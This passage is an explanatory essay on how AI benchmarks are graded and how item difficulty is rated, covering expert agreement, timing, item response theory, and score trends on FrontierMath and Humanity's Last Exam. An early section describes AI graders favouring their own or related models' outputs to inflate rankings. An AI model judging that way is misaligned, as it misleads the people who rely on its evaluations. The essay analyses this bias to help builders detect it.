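For the same reason, GPT-4.1's small lead over the physicians doesn't show that it has better medical judgment. A grader that consistently gave the verdict most physicians would give could agree with them more often than they agree with each other, because it would avoid individual physicians' occasional mistakes.

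An AI grader with a 13% error rate is good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model meets an absolute standard of, say, 75%. If the errors are equally likely in both directions and affect all models equally, a model that meets 80% of the criteria will score about 72%, and one that meets 60% will score about 57%. The better model still ranks first, although the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, but it would wrongly miss the 75% standard.

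This calculation is weakest where it assumes that mistakes are independent. Experts who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other when they are wrong, and an AI grader that learned the same belief from their textbooks will agree with them. If a medical guideline changed last year and many physicians haven't noticed, they and the AI grader would mark down a response that followed the new guideline, and the validation would show excellent agreement. To find such errors, the builder has to compare some verdicts with evidence from outside the group, such as the guideline itself.

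An AI grader can agree with experts because it shares their tastes. The lawyers in JudgmentBench seemed to favor longer documents, so an AI grader could match many of their choices by rewarding length. A builder can test for this by padding some responses and checking whether the AI grader's scores rise.

AI graders may also favor their own outputs. This can change a ranking without lowering the overall agreement rate, which is the same whichever model the errors help. Suppose experts find that two models each meet 50 of 100 criteria, and an AI grader makes ten mistakes on each. For the model unrelated to the grader, five mistakes give undeserved credit and five withhold deserved credit, so its score stays at 50. For the model related to the grader, eight mistakes give undeserved credit and two withhold deserved credit, so its score rises to 56. The grader agrees with the experts 90% of the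 time on both models, but its errors give the related model a six-point lead.

The obvious precaution is to report the AI grader's errors separately for each model, including whether they raise or lower its score. GDPval's separate results for each model showed that its grader agreed less with experts on capable OpenAI models. Using a grader from another company helps when the concern is limited to one company's models, but most comparisons include models from all the major developers. Averaging the verdicts of graders from several companies is probably better, although models trained on similar text may still share some preferences.

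Disagreement between experts is hidden when only one expert labels each case. An AI grader could match one HealthBench physician perfectly and still disagree with the next on more than a fifth of cases. Choosing a physician with average standards wouldn't solve this, because HealthBench physicians differed little in strictness and disagreed mostly about individual cases.

A third expert improves accuracy a lot for modest extra work. If three physicians each have the same 87% accuracy and make mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right about 95% of the time. The third only has to grade the cases on which the first two disagree, since two matching verdicts are already a majority. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, that would add about 11% to the number of verdicts. The benefit is smaller if experts tend to make the same mistakes.

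The builder should also record which cases needed a third opinion. An AI grader's average performance comes mostly from easy cases, which almost any competent grader would get right. If it agrees with the majority on 95% of the easy cases but only 50% of the disputed ones, its overall agreement rate will still look good. Yet the disputed cases may decide which of two strong models ranks first.

The choice of AI grader can affect results even when every question has one correct answer. In Omni-MATH-2, a corrected set of competition mathematics problems, an AI grader compares the model's answer with the reference answer. Changing the grader changed the ranking of the models, and graders disagreed more often on the harder problems. Hard problems often have complicated answers, and even a grader that doesn't have to solve the problem may need some mathematics to recognize that two complicated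 expressions are equal.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two models take a test of 1,000 problems, and both solve all the easy ones. On the hard ones, model A gives 120 correct answers and model B gives 100. A weak grader marks 30 of A's correct answers wrong because A tends to write them in an unusual form, but it marks only five of B's wrong. The scores on the hard problems are then 90 for A and 95 for B. The grader's error rate is 3% for A, 0.5% for B and 1.75% for the two together (35 mistakes in 2,000 answers), which would look excellent in most validations.

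A builder can look for this problem cheaply by running two different AI graders on every response and sending their disagreements to an expert. The expert should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree, particularly among the hardest problems, because both graders can miss the same correct answer.

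## How is a difficulty rating set?

Builders of AI evaluations rate difficulty in five main ways, and the ratings look quite different.

| Method | Example | What a rating looks like |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's judgment on a scale | GDPval | 3 out of 5 |
| The education level or tier an item is written for | FrontierMath | Tier 4, research level |
| The time a specialist needs | Timed software tasks | 56 minutes |
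| The share of people who solve it | School mathematics competitions | 30% of students |
| The share of models that solve it | *BioEVAL* | 5 of 21 models |

### Expert judgment

Asking an expert for a difficulty rating is cheap, because reviewers have to read the item anyway. At $100 an hour, two extra minutes cost about $3. GDPval's reviewers rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 and estimated how long it would take. Patwardhan and colleagues report that, for the 220 public tasks, the middle half of the ratings fell between 3 and 4, while the middle half of the time estimates ran from 2.4 to 10 hours. So the scale barely separated tasks with very different estimated times. Ratings also may not be comparable across occupations, since a nurse's 4 and an accountant's 4 need not mean the same thing.

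MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems, has five difficulty levels. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) calls such labels coarse. They don't show which of two problems at the same level is harder, or how far apart two levels are. Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics, uses a finer scale from 1 to 10. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* also describes a rough 1-to-10 scale, on which 1 is an easy word problem and 10 is the hardest problem ever set in a high-school competition. Fixed end points help raters use the numbers in the same way, but a scale that ends at high-school competitions can't rank research problems.

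People may find it easier to compare the difficulty of two items than to rate each one separately. Ding and colleagues tried this with 50 participants and took the majority view of five people on each pair. Many participants said they had trouble ranking science or common-sense questions, but not arithmetic word problems. This is probably because the steps in an arithmetic problem are visible, whereas a factual question is easy for anyone who knows the fact. Experts who write factual questions have the same problem, because they already know the answer.

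### Education level or tier

An author can assign a tier at almost no cost, and readers know roughly what "undergraduate" means. Epoch AI describes Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. After Epoch AI's corrections of June 2026, the first three tiers have 295 problems and Tier 4 has 43. But the labels have shifted. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, which describes a competition held before Tier 4 was added, calls the tiers roughly undergraduate, graduate and research level, so "research level" then meant Tier 3.

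The main weakness of rating difficulty by education level is that it describes what a solver has to know, and a problem can require little knowledge and still be very hard. FrontierMath has a separate "background rating" for the knowledge required. Of the 23 problems in the competition, 16 were in Tier 3 and seven in the lower tiers, but eight needed no more than an undergraduate background. At least one of those eight was therefore in Tier 3 and must have been hard for some other reason.

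### Estimated time and measured time

Task times are easier to compare across professions than ratings out of 5, because an hour means the same in all of them. But some published times are experts' guesses, while others were measured as people did the task.

GDPval's times are estimates, averaged over several experts. OpenAI's median is 5.0 hours for the 220 public tasks and 4.0 hours for all 1,320. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) reports a median of 2.34 hours for the same 220 tasks, apparently from annotations that the data company Snorkel AI added later. It also introduces GDPWorks, 83 tasks from 36 further occupations, with a median of 4.0 hours. That is much longer than Snorkel AI's median for the 220 GDPval tasks but shorter than OpenAI's. It is unclear whether Snorkel AI's times were measured or estimated, because the paper calls them "recorded" in the main text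 and "estimates" in an appendix.

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, directly measures how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had skilled professionals attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. They used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's rating is the geometric mean of its successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a rating of √(1 × 4), or two hours. At $100 an hour, the attempts would cost about $253,000, or $1,700 for each of the 148 tasks with measured times. The researchers had to rely on estimates for another 21 tasks.

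Timing one person on a task is only slightly more accurate than estimating how long the task takes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at four hours could easily take one hour or 16. Timing several people on the same task is clearly more accurate, and four successful attempts reduce the factor of three to its square root, about 1.7.

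Even a precise time depends on who did the work. On a small set of tasks from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people METR hires have less context than someone doing the same work in their job. The time also depends on the tools used. In *Joules-to-GDP*, experts who used AI spent about 23% less time on average than those who didn't.

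Failed attempts are another problem because only successes count toward the rating, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at Kwa and colleagues' longer tasks succeeded. If only the quickest experts finish a task, its rating is their time. If nobody finishes, METR uses an estimate, so the hardest tasks tend to have the least reliable ratings.

Timing people on harder tasks also costs more. Paying three people $100 an hour to do a 100-hour task would cost $30,000, even if all of them succeeded. *WeirdML time horizons* instead uses a language model to estimate how long people would take. This is nearly free, but nobody has timed people on those tasks, so the size of the errors in the estimates is unknown.

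### The share of people who solve it

Some mathematics competitions publish the percentage of students who solved each problem, and Ding and colleagues used these figures as a source of difficulty ratings. The data cost a benchmark builder nothing, since the students were taking the test anyway. A new set of private, expert-level questions has no such group of test takers, so the builder has to recruit people to attempt them.

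Epoch AI tested people on FrontierMath in March 2025. About 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams and spent four and a half hours on 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* advertised $150 for each participant and a prize pool of $10,000. Together, these come to about $16,000, or $700 per problem, before the costs of organizing the event.

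The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. These figures are useful as a human score for the whole set, but less useful for rating individual problems. Fifteen of the 23 problems went unsolved, and the results can't show which of those was hardest. Eight teams is also a very small sample. A problem that 30% of such teams could solve would still go unsolved by all eight about 6% of the time.

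The teams might have done better with more expertise and more time. None had a specialist in all four of the advanced subjects, and a team that took the problems one at a time had less than 12 minutes for each. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours.

The competition also showed how much difficulty can vary within a tier. It had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the results by tier, which raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%. But the same adjustment gave OpenAI's o4-mini a score of 37%, though it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were probably easier than most others in those tiers.

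### The share of models that solve it

Running models on short questions is cheap, and benchmark builders usually do it anyway. Long tasks cost more. In *Joules-to-GDP*, one attempt at a GDPval task by the model GLM 5.2 cost $1.92 on average. At that price, running 12 models 32 times each would cost about $740 per task before any grading.

A difficulty rating based on the share of models that solve an item depends on which models the builder picks. If 12 weak models all fail an item and 12 strong ones all solve it, the rating is 0% using only the weak models, 100% using only the strong ones and 50% using all 24. The rating also goes out of date as models improve.

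### Item response theory

Shares of people and shares of models both mix up two things, the difficulty of the item and the ability of whoever tried it. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the two together. It starts from a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 for each right or wrong answer. The two-parameter version, which *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses to analyze MMLU, is

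P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

P is the probability that a particular test-taker solves a particular item, and exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The test-taker's ability is *θ* (theta). The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of solving it. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

Suppose a test-taker has an ability of 1 and each item's discrimination, *a*, is 1. The chance of solving an item of difficulty 0 is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. For an item of difficulty 2, it is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27%. If *a* were 3, the chances would be 95% and 5%, so an item with high discrimination separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it more sharply. Multiple-choice items need an extra term for guessing, because even a very weak test-taker will get one in four right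 when there are four options.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties at the start, so the software finds the values that best fit the table. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes one method, in which the program guesses all the values, adjusts the abilities while holding the item values fixed, then adjusts the item values while holding the abilities fixed, and repeats until the values barely change.

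Suppose finalists in a competition, with an ability of 2, solve problem A half the time, and ordinary entrants, with an ability of 0, solve problem B 40% of the time. With *a* equal to 1, A has a difficulty of 2 and B has a difficulty of only 0.4, so A is rated harder even though it is solved more often. This comparison works only if the table shows that the finalists are stronger, for instance because both groups answered some of the same questions.

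The scale has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Researchers often set the average ability to 0. A difficulty of 2 in one study therefore can't be compared with a 2 in another unless the studies share items or test-takers. Conventions for *a* also differ. Takayama and Shimizu multiply it by 1.702, which would turn the 73% above into 85%.

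Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use IRT to rate the items in 25 benchmarks. They object that a plain failure rate ignores how capable the failing models are. This is a good argument for IRT in general, but their one-parameter model, which gives every item the same discrimination, only partly solves the problem. If every model attempts every item equally often, two items with the same number of correct answers get the same difficulty, whichever models solved them. The ratings then rank the items in the same order as failure rates would and change only the distances between them. The one-parameter model helps more when different test-takers answered different items. A two-parameter model can also take into account which test-takers solved which items.

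### How many test-takers does IRT need?

Research on human tests suggests using at least 100 people for the simplest model and several hundred for the two-parameter one. *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form* cites recommendations of 250 to 750 for more complex models, depending on test length, and notes no agreed standard. In *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, the software was especially likely to fail to find a stable solution with samples of 25 or 50. With a sample of 100, the items came out in roughly the right order, but accurate difficulty values required at least 500 people.

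An item's difficulty, *b*, is hard to estimate precisely from a few test-takers, even in a simplified case where every test-taker's ability is known and *a* is 1. The standard error of *b* is then 1 / √(sum of P(1 − P)), where P is a test-taker's chance of answering correctly and the sum covers everyone who tried the item. It is smallest when everyone has a 50% chance, which makes it 2/√*n* for *n* test-takers. The 95% margin for *b* is therefore at least 1.1 with 12 test-takers, 0.4 with 100 and 0.2 with 500. Since most abilities lie between −2 and 2, a margin of 1.1 can make a medium item look easy or hard.

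Real margins are wider, especially for hard items. Someone with an ability of 0 has less than a 1% chance of solving an item of difficulty 5, so their attempt provides very little information. About 38 such people would provide as much information as one person with a 50% chance.

With sparse data, a single answer can also change a rating a lot. If one of 12 test-takers with an ability of 0 solves an item, its estimated difficulty is 2.4. If two solve it, the estimate is 1.6. If nobody solves it, the data don't put an upper limit on its difficulty, and any number the software gives depends on the software's starting assumptions. This would apply to the 15 problems that no FrontierMath team solved.

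AI evaluations often have few test-takers. Takayama and Shimizu point out that running the same model again reduces random noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker. Sun and colleagues ran 12 models up to 32 times on each item of most benchmarks. They chose models with a wide range of ability and concluded that 12 were enough because leaving one out made little difference. The ratings are therefore stable within this group, but another dozen models might give different ones. Treating the 384 runs as separate test-takers would shrink the smallest possible margin to 0.2. With 12 models, the true margin could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1, depending on how much models of similar ability differ on the same item.

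*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* uses 1,000 models, but they come from only about nine families, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. Many are also small, so they would fail nearly every item on a hard expert-written test and provide little information about it.

Takayama and Shimizu get more information from each model by recording the probability it gives to the correct option. Two models may both choose a wrong option, but one that gave the correct option a 45% probability was much closer than one that gave it 2%. In simulations, adding test-takers with these probabilities improved the item ratings more than adding test-takers with only right or wrong answers. However, many models don't provide these probabilities, and the method doesn't suit models that reason at length before answering.

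### Difficulty depends on the rubric

The builder of an open-ended item has to decide what counts as solving it. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point criteria, and a model has a 70% chance of meeting each one independently. The model passes 85% of the time if the threshold is six points, 65% if it is seven and 38% if it is eight. Raising the threshold from six to eight would change the same task's difficulty rating from easy to hard.

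ClinConsensus, the Chinese medical benchmark, shows the same effect with real responses. The 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested met 39.6–52.1% of the criteria on average but scored 17.8–32.9% with the threshold of 10.

The mix of criteria in a rubric can also make a case look harder. ClinConsensus has 900 cases of low difficulty, 800 of medium and 800 of high. Its physicians wrote a larger share of general criteria for simple cases and a larger share of case-specific ones for complex cases. Suppose a model meets 60% of general criteria and 40% of case-specific ones (both figures are invented). It would score 50% on a rubric with 15 criteria of each kind, but 43% on one with five general and 25 case-specific criteria. The larger share of case-specific criteria is reasonable if the patient's situation calls for more specialized advice, but the score alone can't show whether it does.

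When graders compare a response with a professional's work, difficulty also depends on how good that work is. In *Joules-to-GDP*, an AI grader judged that GLM 5.2 matched or beat experts only about half as often when the experts had used AI as when they hadn't, even though the tasks were the same.

Tying the threshold to human performance makes a rating easier to interpret. For machine learning tasks with a numerical score, Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An eight-hour rating then means a model has to do about as well as a professional does in eight hours. If the builder later changes the rubric or the threshold, they must recalculate any rating based on the share of people or models that pass.

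IRT can also handle scores with several levels by estimating how much ability each level requires, but this needs even more data. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters* (Jiang, Wang and Weiss, 2016) simulated tests that measure several abilities with multi-level scores. It found that 500 test-takers were usually enough, but a 240-item test needed 1,000. Few builders can find that many different models able to attempt expert-level open-ended tasks.

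### Combining several experts' ratings

Most evaluation builders set a difficulty rating by averaging experts' ratings. According to Ding and colleagues, each GPQA question's rating is the mean of two expert validators' ratings on a four-point scale. Averaging reduces the effect of one careless rater, but it can hide a serious disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 4 give the same 2.5 as ratings of 2 and 3. Publishing the individual ratings keeps such disagreements visible.

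The ordinary mean is a poor way to combine time estimates because one high guess can dominate it. If three experts estimate 2, 3 and 20 hours, the mean is 8.3 hours, the median is 3 and the geometric mean is 4.9. The geometric mean is usually the best choice when experts disagree by multiples, but a builder who suspects that the 20 is a typo should check with the expert.

Some raters also give higher difficulty ratings than others for the same items. If every rater scores the same 20 items first, the builder can see that one averages 3.5 and another 2.5, and adjust for the difference in their later ratings. Without shared items, the builder can't tell whether the first rater tends to rate higher or had harder items.

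Large disagreements need a third expert, and the builder must decide what counts as large. If two experts' time estimates are as noisy as those METR studied and their errors are independent, they will differ by more than a factor of ten on about one item in eight. Sending only those items to a third expert would keep the cost down. The third expert should try to solve the item, or at least outline a solution, and then read the other experts' reasons. One of those experts may have found a shortcut that the item's author missed, or noticed that the question is ambiguous.

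When experts disagree about a question's difficulty, they often have different solvers in mind. A tax question may take a tax lawyer 20 minutes and a general lawyer a whole day, and both estimates can be right. Builders can prevent much of this disagreement by specifying the solver in the instructions, for example a specialist in the topic who has internet access but no AI tools.

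## Do difficulty ratings predict what AI systems find hard?

Human difficulty ratings predict fairly well which groups of questions AI models will do worse on, but they are poor at predicting which individual questions the models will fail.

### Groups of questions and single questions

*RIDE* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) tested 35 models on 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems rated on the Art of Problem Solving scale. The models' average accuracy tended to fall as the rating rose, with a Spearman correlation of −0.52. For individual questions, the correlation between the rating and the share of models that failed was only 0.34. Replacing that share with a difficulty estimate from item response theory made almost no difference.

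The Spearman correlation of −0.52 is less reliable than it looks. Li and colleagues also report a Kendall correlation, which compares every pair of difficulty levels. Its value of −0.511 is consistent with ten levels, with the models doing worse on the harder level in 34 of the 45 pairs. With only ten levels, chance would produce a Spearman correlation this strong about one time in eight. The "human" ratings may also be partly machine-made, because DeepMath appears to have used a language model to apply the scale. DeepMath also consists mostly of hard questions, which narrows the range of ratings and tends to weaken any correlation.

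Results on MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school mathematics problems with five human-assigned difficulty levels, look more encouraging. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) estimated each problem's difficulty from the answers of 140 models. The median estimate generally rose with the human-assigned level, with exceptions such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. The estimates also varied more within the higher levels.

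The two results are compatible, because averages hide the variation between questions. In an invented example, a test has 100 questions at each of five levels, and the models' average success rate falls in equal steps from 70% at level 1 to 50% at level 5. Within each level, success rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The averages for two neighboring levels will be in the right order about 96% of the time. But a random level 5 question will be easier for the models than a random level 1 question 24% of the time. For questions from neighboring levels, the one rated harder will be easier for the models 43% of the time, so the rating is only slightly better than a coin toss. The correlation across single questions is 0.33, almost the same as in Li and colleagues' study.

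Studies outside mathematics show a similar pattern. *HUME* (2025) compares people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language and reports a correlation of 0.52 between their results for whole tasks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares single questions from several datasets and finds little or no positive correlation in most of the datasets. In MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the correlation was mostly zero or negative.

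*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, groups items by how many of three people answered them correctly. The model Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the items that all three got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three got wrong, and inspecting those items by hand revealed no single reason. That three people failed an item is also weak evidence that it is hard for people in general.

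Older models' scores were even less closely related to human difficulty. *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on China's college entrance exam and fitted their scores with the curve that item response theory predicts for people. The R² was −0.23, so guessing the average score for every question would have been more accurate than predicting scores from the difficulty ratings. Those ratings came partly from AI judgments, and the models all date from before June 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current systems.

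### Can models judge what is hard for people?

A benchmark builder who can't afford human test-takers might ask a language model how hard each question is. These estimates have mostly been poor so far. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models predicted what percentage of students would solve problems from a US national mathematics assessment. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real percentages at only 0.01 to 0.15, depending on the grade level.

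Larger models aren't necessarily better at estimating how hard a question is for students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that as models get larger, their estimates agree more with one another but still don't match how hard students find the questions. It attributes this to models being unable to set aside what they know when they try to imagine a struggling student. Teachers have the same problem, but they also see their students' mistakes.

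In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admissions test, each with a known difficulty level (easy, medium or hard). On the 217 questions they held back for testing, GPT-4.1 was the most accurate of the language models they prompted, getting 62% of the levels right. GPT-5.4 rated 92% of the medium questions as easy and 95% of the hard ones as easy or medium.

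The newer models' main problem may be where they draw the lines between difficulty levels. At default settings, GPT-5 got 39% of the levels right and GPT-4.1 got 54%, but their rank correlations with the true levels were much closer, at 0.46 and 0.50. GPT-5 ordered the questions almost as well as GPT-4.1, but it rated 89% of the medium questions and all of the hard ones too low. Telling it to answer as a weak student helped. A builder could probably correct much of the error by having the model rate some questions of known difficulty first, then shifting its other ratings to match.

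Models may also contain better information about difficulty than they give when asked. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) looked for this information in 60 models using *probes*, simple formulas that predict a difficulty rating from the numbers inside a model as it processes a question. They trained the probes on 500 questions per dataset. On questions left out of the training, the best probe's predictions correlated with human difficulty at 0.88 for American mathematics competitions and 0.81 for programming contests.

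For school word problems whose ratings came from AI models' results, the best correlation was only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty. They may be right, but the word problems are also different questions from the human-rated ones and probably vary less in difficulty. A cleaner test would use human and model ratings of the same questions. A probe can also pick up features that correlate with difficulty, such as the topic, so the result doesn't show that the model uses information about difficulty when it solves a problem.

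Probes are hard to use in practice when building an evaluation, because training one requires hundreds of questions with reliable human difficulty ratings, which new graduate-level questions rarely have.

### Why people and models diverge

One FrontierMath problem was hard for people partly because its author didn't know about a 2011 preprint. The problem is in Tier 4, the benchmark's research-level tier, and GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve it. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that the model had apparently used the preprint to skip much of the intended work. The Tier 4 label may have been fair for the solution the author had in mind, but the model used a shorter one.

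This was a legitimate solution, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that models may look up mathematics papers. A human specialist who found the preprint would have had the same advantage. But models are trained on many more obscure papers than any specialist has read, so this kind of shortcut probably helps models more often.

Long calculations are also harder for people than for models. Epoch AI observes that the time limit in high-school competitions is especially hard on people, and that the best contestants look for shortcuts to avoid the algebra. A model can work through the equations. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* attributes that model's record scores to problems that need deep background knowledge and precise calculation. An expert who rates a problem by the hours of work it takes can therefore overestimate its difficulty for a model.

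Tools and guessable answers can together make a problem even easier for a model. Suppose a question asks how many ways a 22-sided polygon can be cut into triangles along non-crossing lines between its corners. A person without a computer needs a formula and a reason to believe it. A model can write a program that counts the ways for polygons with three to seven sides, get 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42, and recognize the Catalan numbers, a famous sequence. It can then give the right answer, 6,564,120,420, without proving that the pattern holds. A question that asked for a proof would be harder for the model, but perhaps no harder for a mathematician who already had the formula.

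Some problems are easier for people than for AI models. The first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was the easiest for human contestants, but no publicly available model solved it on MathArena, a site that tests models on competitions. The problem is about covering a triangle of points with lines. The key step is to notice that one line must run along a side of the triangle, which reduces the problem to a small case. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* connects the models' failure to their weak spatial intuition.

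Unfamiliar wording can also make a question harder for a model. Li and colleagues trained a model to rewrite questions so that other models would fail them. Some rewrites changed only the phrasing. In a question about a table tennis tournament, "twice as many right-handed players as left-handed players" became "R = 2L", with the letters defined. The answer was still 36, but Qwen2.5-72B solved only the original. On questions of medium difficulty, such changes lowered the models' accuracy from 69% to 56%. Li and colleagues assumed that people would find both versions equally hard, but didn't test this assumption.

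### How ratings age

A question passes a model filter when the specific models tested at the time fail to answer it. Scientific American reports that mathematicians writing problems for Epoch AI in 2025 earned $7,500 for each one that o4-mini couldn't solve. That gave them a strong reason to look for o4-mini's weaknesses, which later models may not share.

Chance also affects which questions pass. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 private Tier 4 problems, in two different setups. The model solved six each time, but only four were the same. If the first run had served as a filter, it would have kept 42 problems as too hard for GPT-5 Pro, but the model solved two of them in the second run.

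A problem with many steps can quickly become much easier for AI models after a moderate gain in their reliability at each step. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a Tier 4 problem with seven conceptual steps, and only one of 11 attempts by AI models got the right answer, though together the attempts covered most of the solution. If a model completes each step correctly 71% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will get all seven right about one time in 11. At 95% per step, it would succeed 70% of the time.

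Expert ratings can stop being useful in the same way. GPT-5.4 Pro still did worse on the harder tier, solving about 50% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4. Claude Fable 5, tested after Epoch AI had corrected the answer keys, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Tier 4 problems may still be harder for people, but the label no longer predicted where the best model would fail.

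Li and colleagues tested the stability of their difficulty ratings by adding five models to the original 35, and the order of the questions barely changed. This suggests that the ratings are stable when a few models are added, but the original models still supplied seven-eighths of the answers. Recalculating the ratings using only models released a year later would better test whether they go out of date.

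### How scores rose on two hard tests

When Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, the best score was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

The first score was low partly because the model filter had removed questions that leading models of the time could answer. The early models also worked without tools. A model that can search the web has an advantage on questions about obscure facts, and may also find published answers unless the tester blocks them. The increase of 66 points therefore reflects better models, better access to information and possibly some leaked answers. Errors in the answer keys also make the remaining gap look larger than it is. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, as the makers' review suggests, and Claude Fable 5.2 matched none of them, it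 answered about 88% of the other questions correctly.

Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose even faster.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original, after two fixes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

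QbitAI reported the last of these scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Two of the 43 corrected problems are public and don't count toward the score, so 97.6% is 40 out of 41.

The test changed between the first score and the last. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 one problem turned out to have a faulty grader and another a faulty statement. Five earlier results gained a point when Epoch AI regraded the first problem. The much larger corrections in June probably account for almost half of the jump from 38% to 88%, but they can't explain the earlier rise from 5% to 38%.

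The test settings also matter. The current version lets a model use up to a million tokens (pieces of text) per problem and run Python code. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI's FrontierMath results differed from Epoch's because OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. OpenAI's access to some of the problems is less likely to explain the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it couldn't, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

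### Reporting scores by difficulty band

A test's overall score depends on its mix of easy and hard questions as well as on the model. If a share *w* of the questions falls in each difficulty band, and the model solves a share *s* of that band, then

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

This means that two tests can rank the same models differently, as in this invented example:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Test with 80% easy questions | Test with 50% easy questions |
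|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 30% | 82% | 62.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 45% | 81% | 67.5% |

Model A scores higher on the first test and model B on the second, although neither model has changed. Publishing a score for each difficulty band lets readers weight the scores to match the mix of difficulty in their own work. Each band needs enough questions for its score to be precise, however. If the first test has 200 questions, only 40 are hard, and model B's 45% on those has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

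It also matters whether the bands come from human ratings or from models' results. Human ratings show what kind of work a model can do, but models may not do worst in the top band. Bands based on models' results separate models better, but the hardest band is by definition the one where those models did badly, so a new model with different weaknesses will look unusually strong there. The builder should publish the date of the ratings and the names of the models behind them, and leave out the model under evaluation when calculating them.

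Sun and colleagues examined the spread of question difficulty in 25 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight had a gap of at least 0.1 between the difficulty of one question and the next. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, had a gap of 0.18, and its five largest gaps together covered half the scale. A model that improved only on problems within a gap would not score higher. Small tests naturally have larger gaps, but HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, had one of 0.17.

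Neither scores nor gains are directly comparable between two tests of different difficulty. Under the simplest form of item response theory, going from 5% to 10% takes the same increase in ability as going from 50% to 68% on a test whose questions are all equally hard, even though the second gain looks much larger. To put two tests on a common scale, test builders have to run the same models on both, with the same tools and budget, and include models that score well away from 0% and 100% on each.

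GPT-6 Astra's results show what happens without such overlap in difficulty. It solved nearly all of Tier 4 but only 3% of the 68 unsolved problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős set. Some of that difference arises because the Erdős problems require a formal proof, while Tier 4 requires only an answer. But a wide range of problems are harder than almost everything in Tier 4 and easier than most of the Erdős set, and a model that became much better at those would gain very little on either test.
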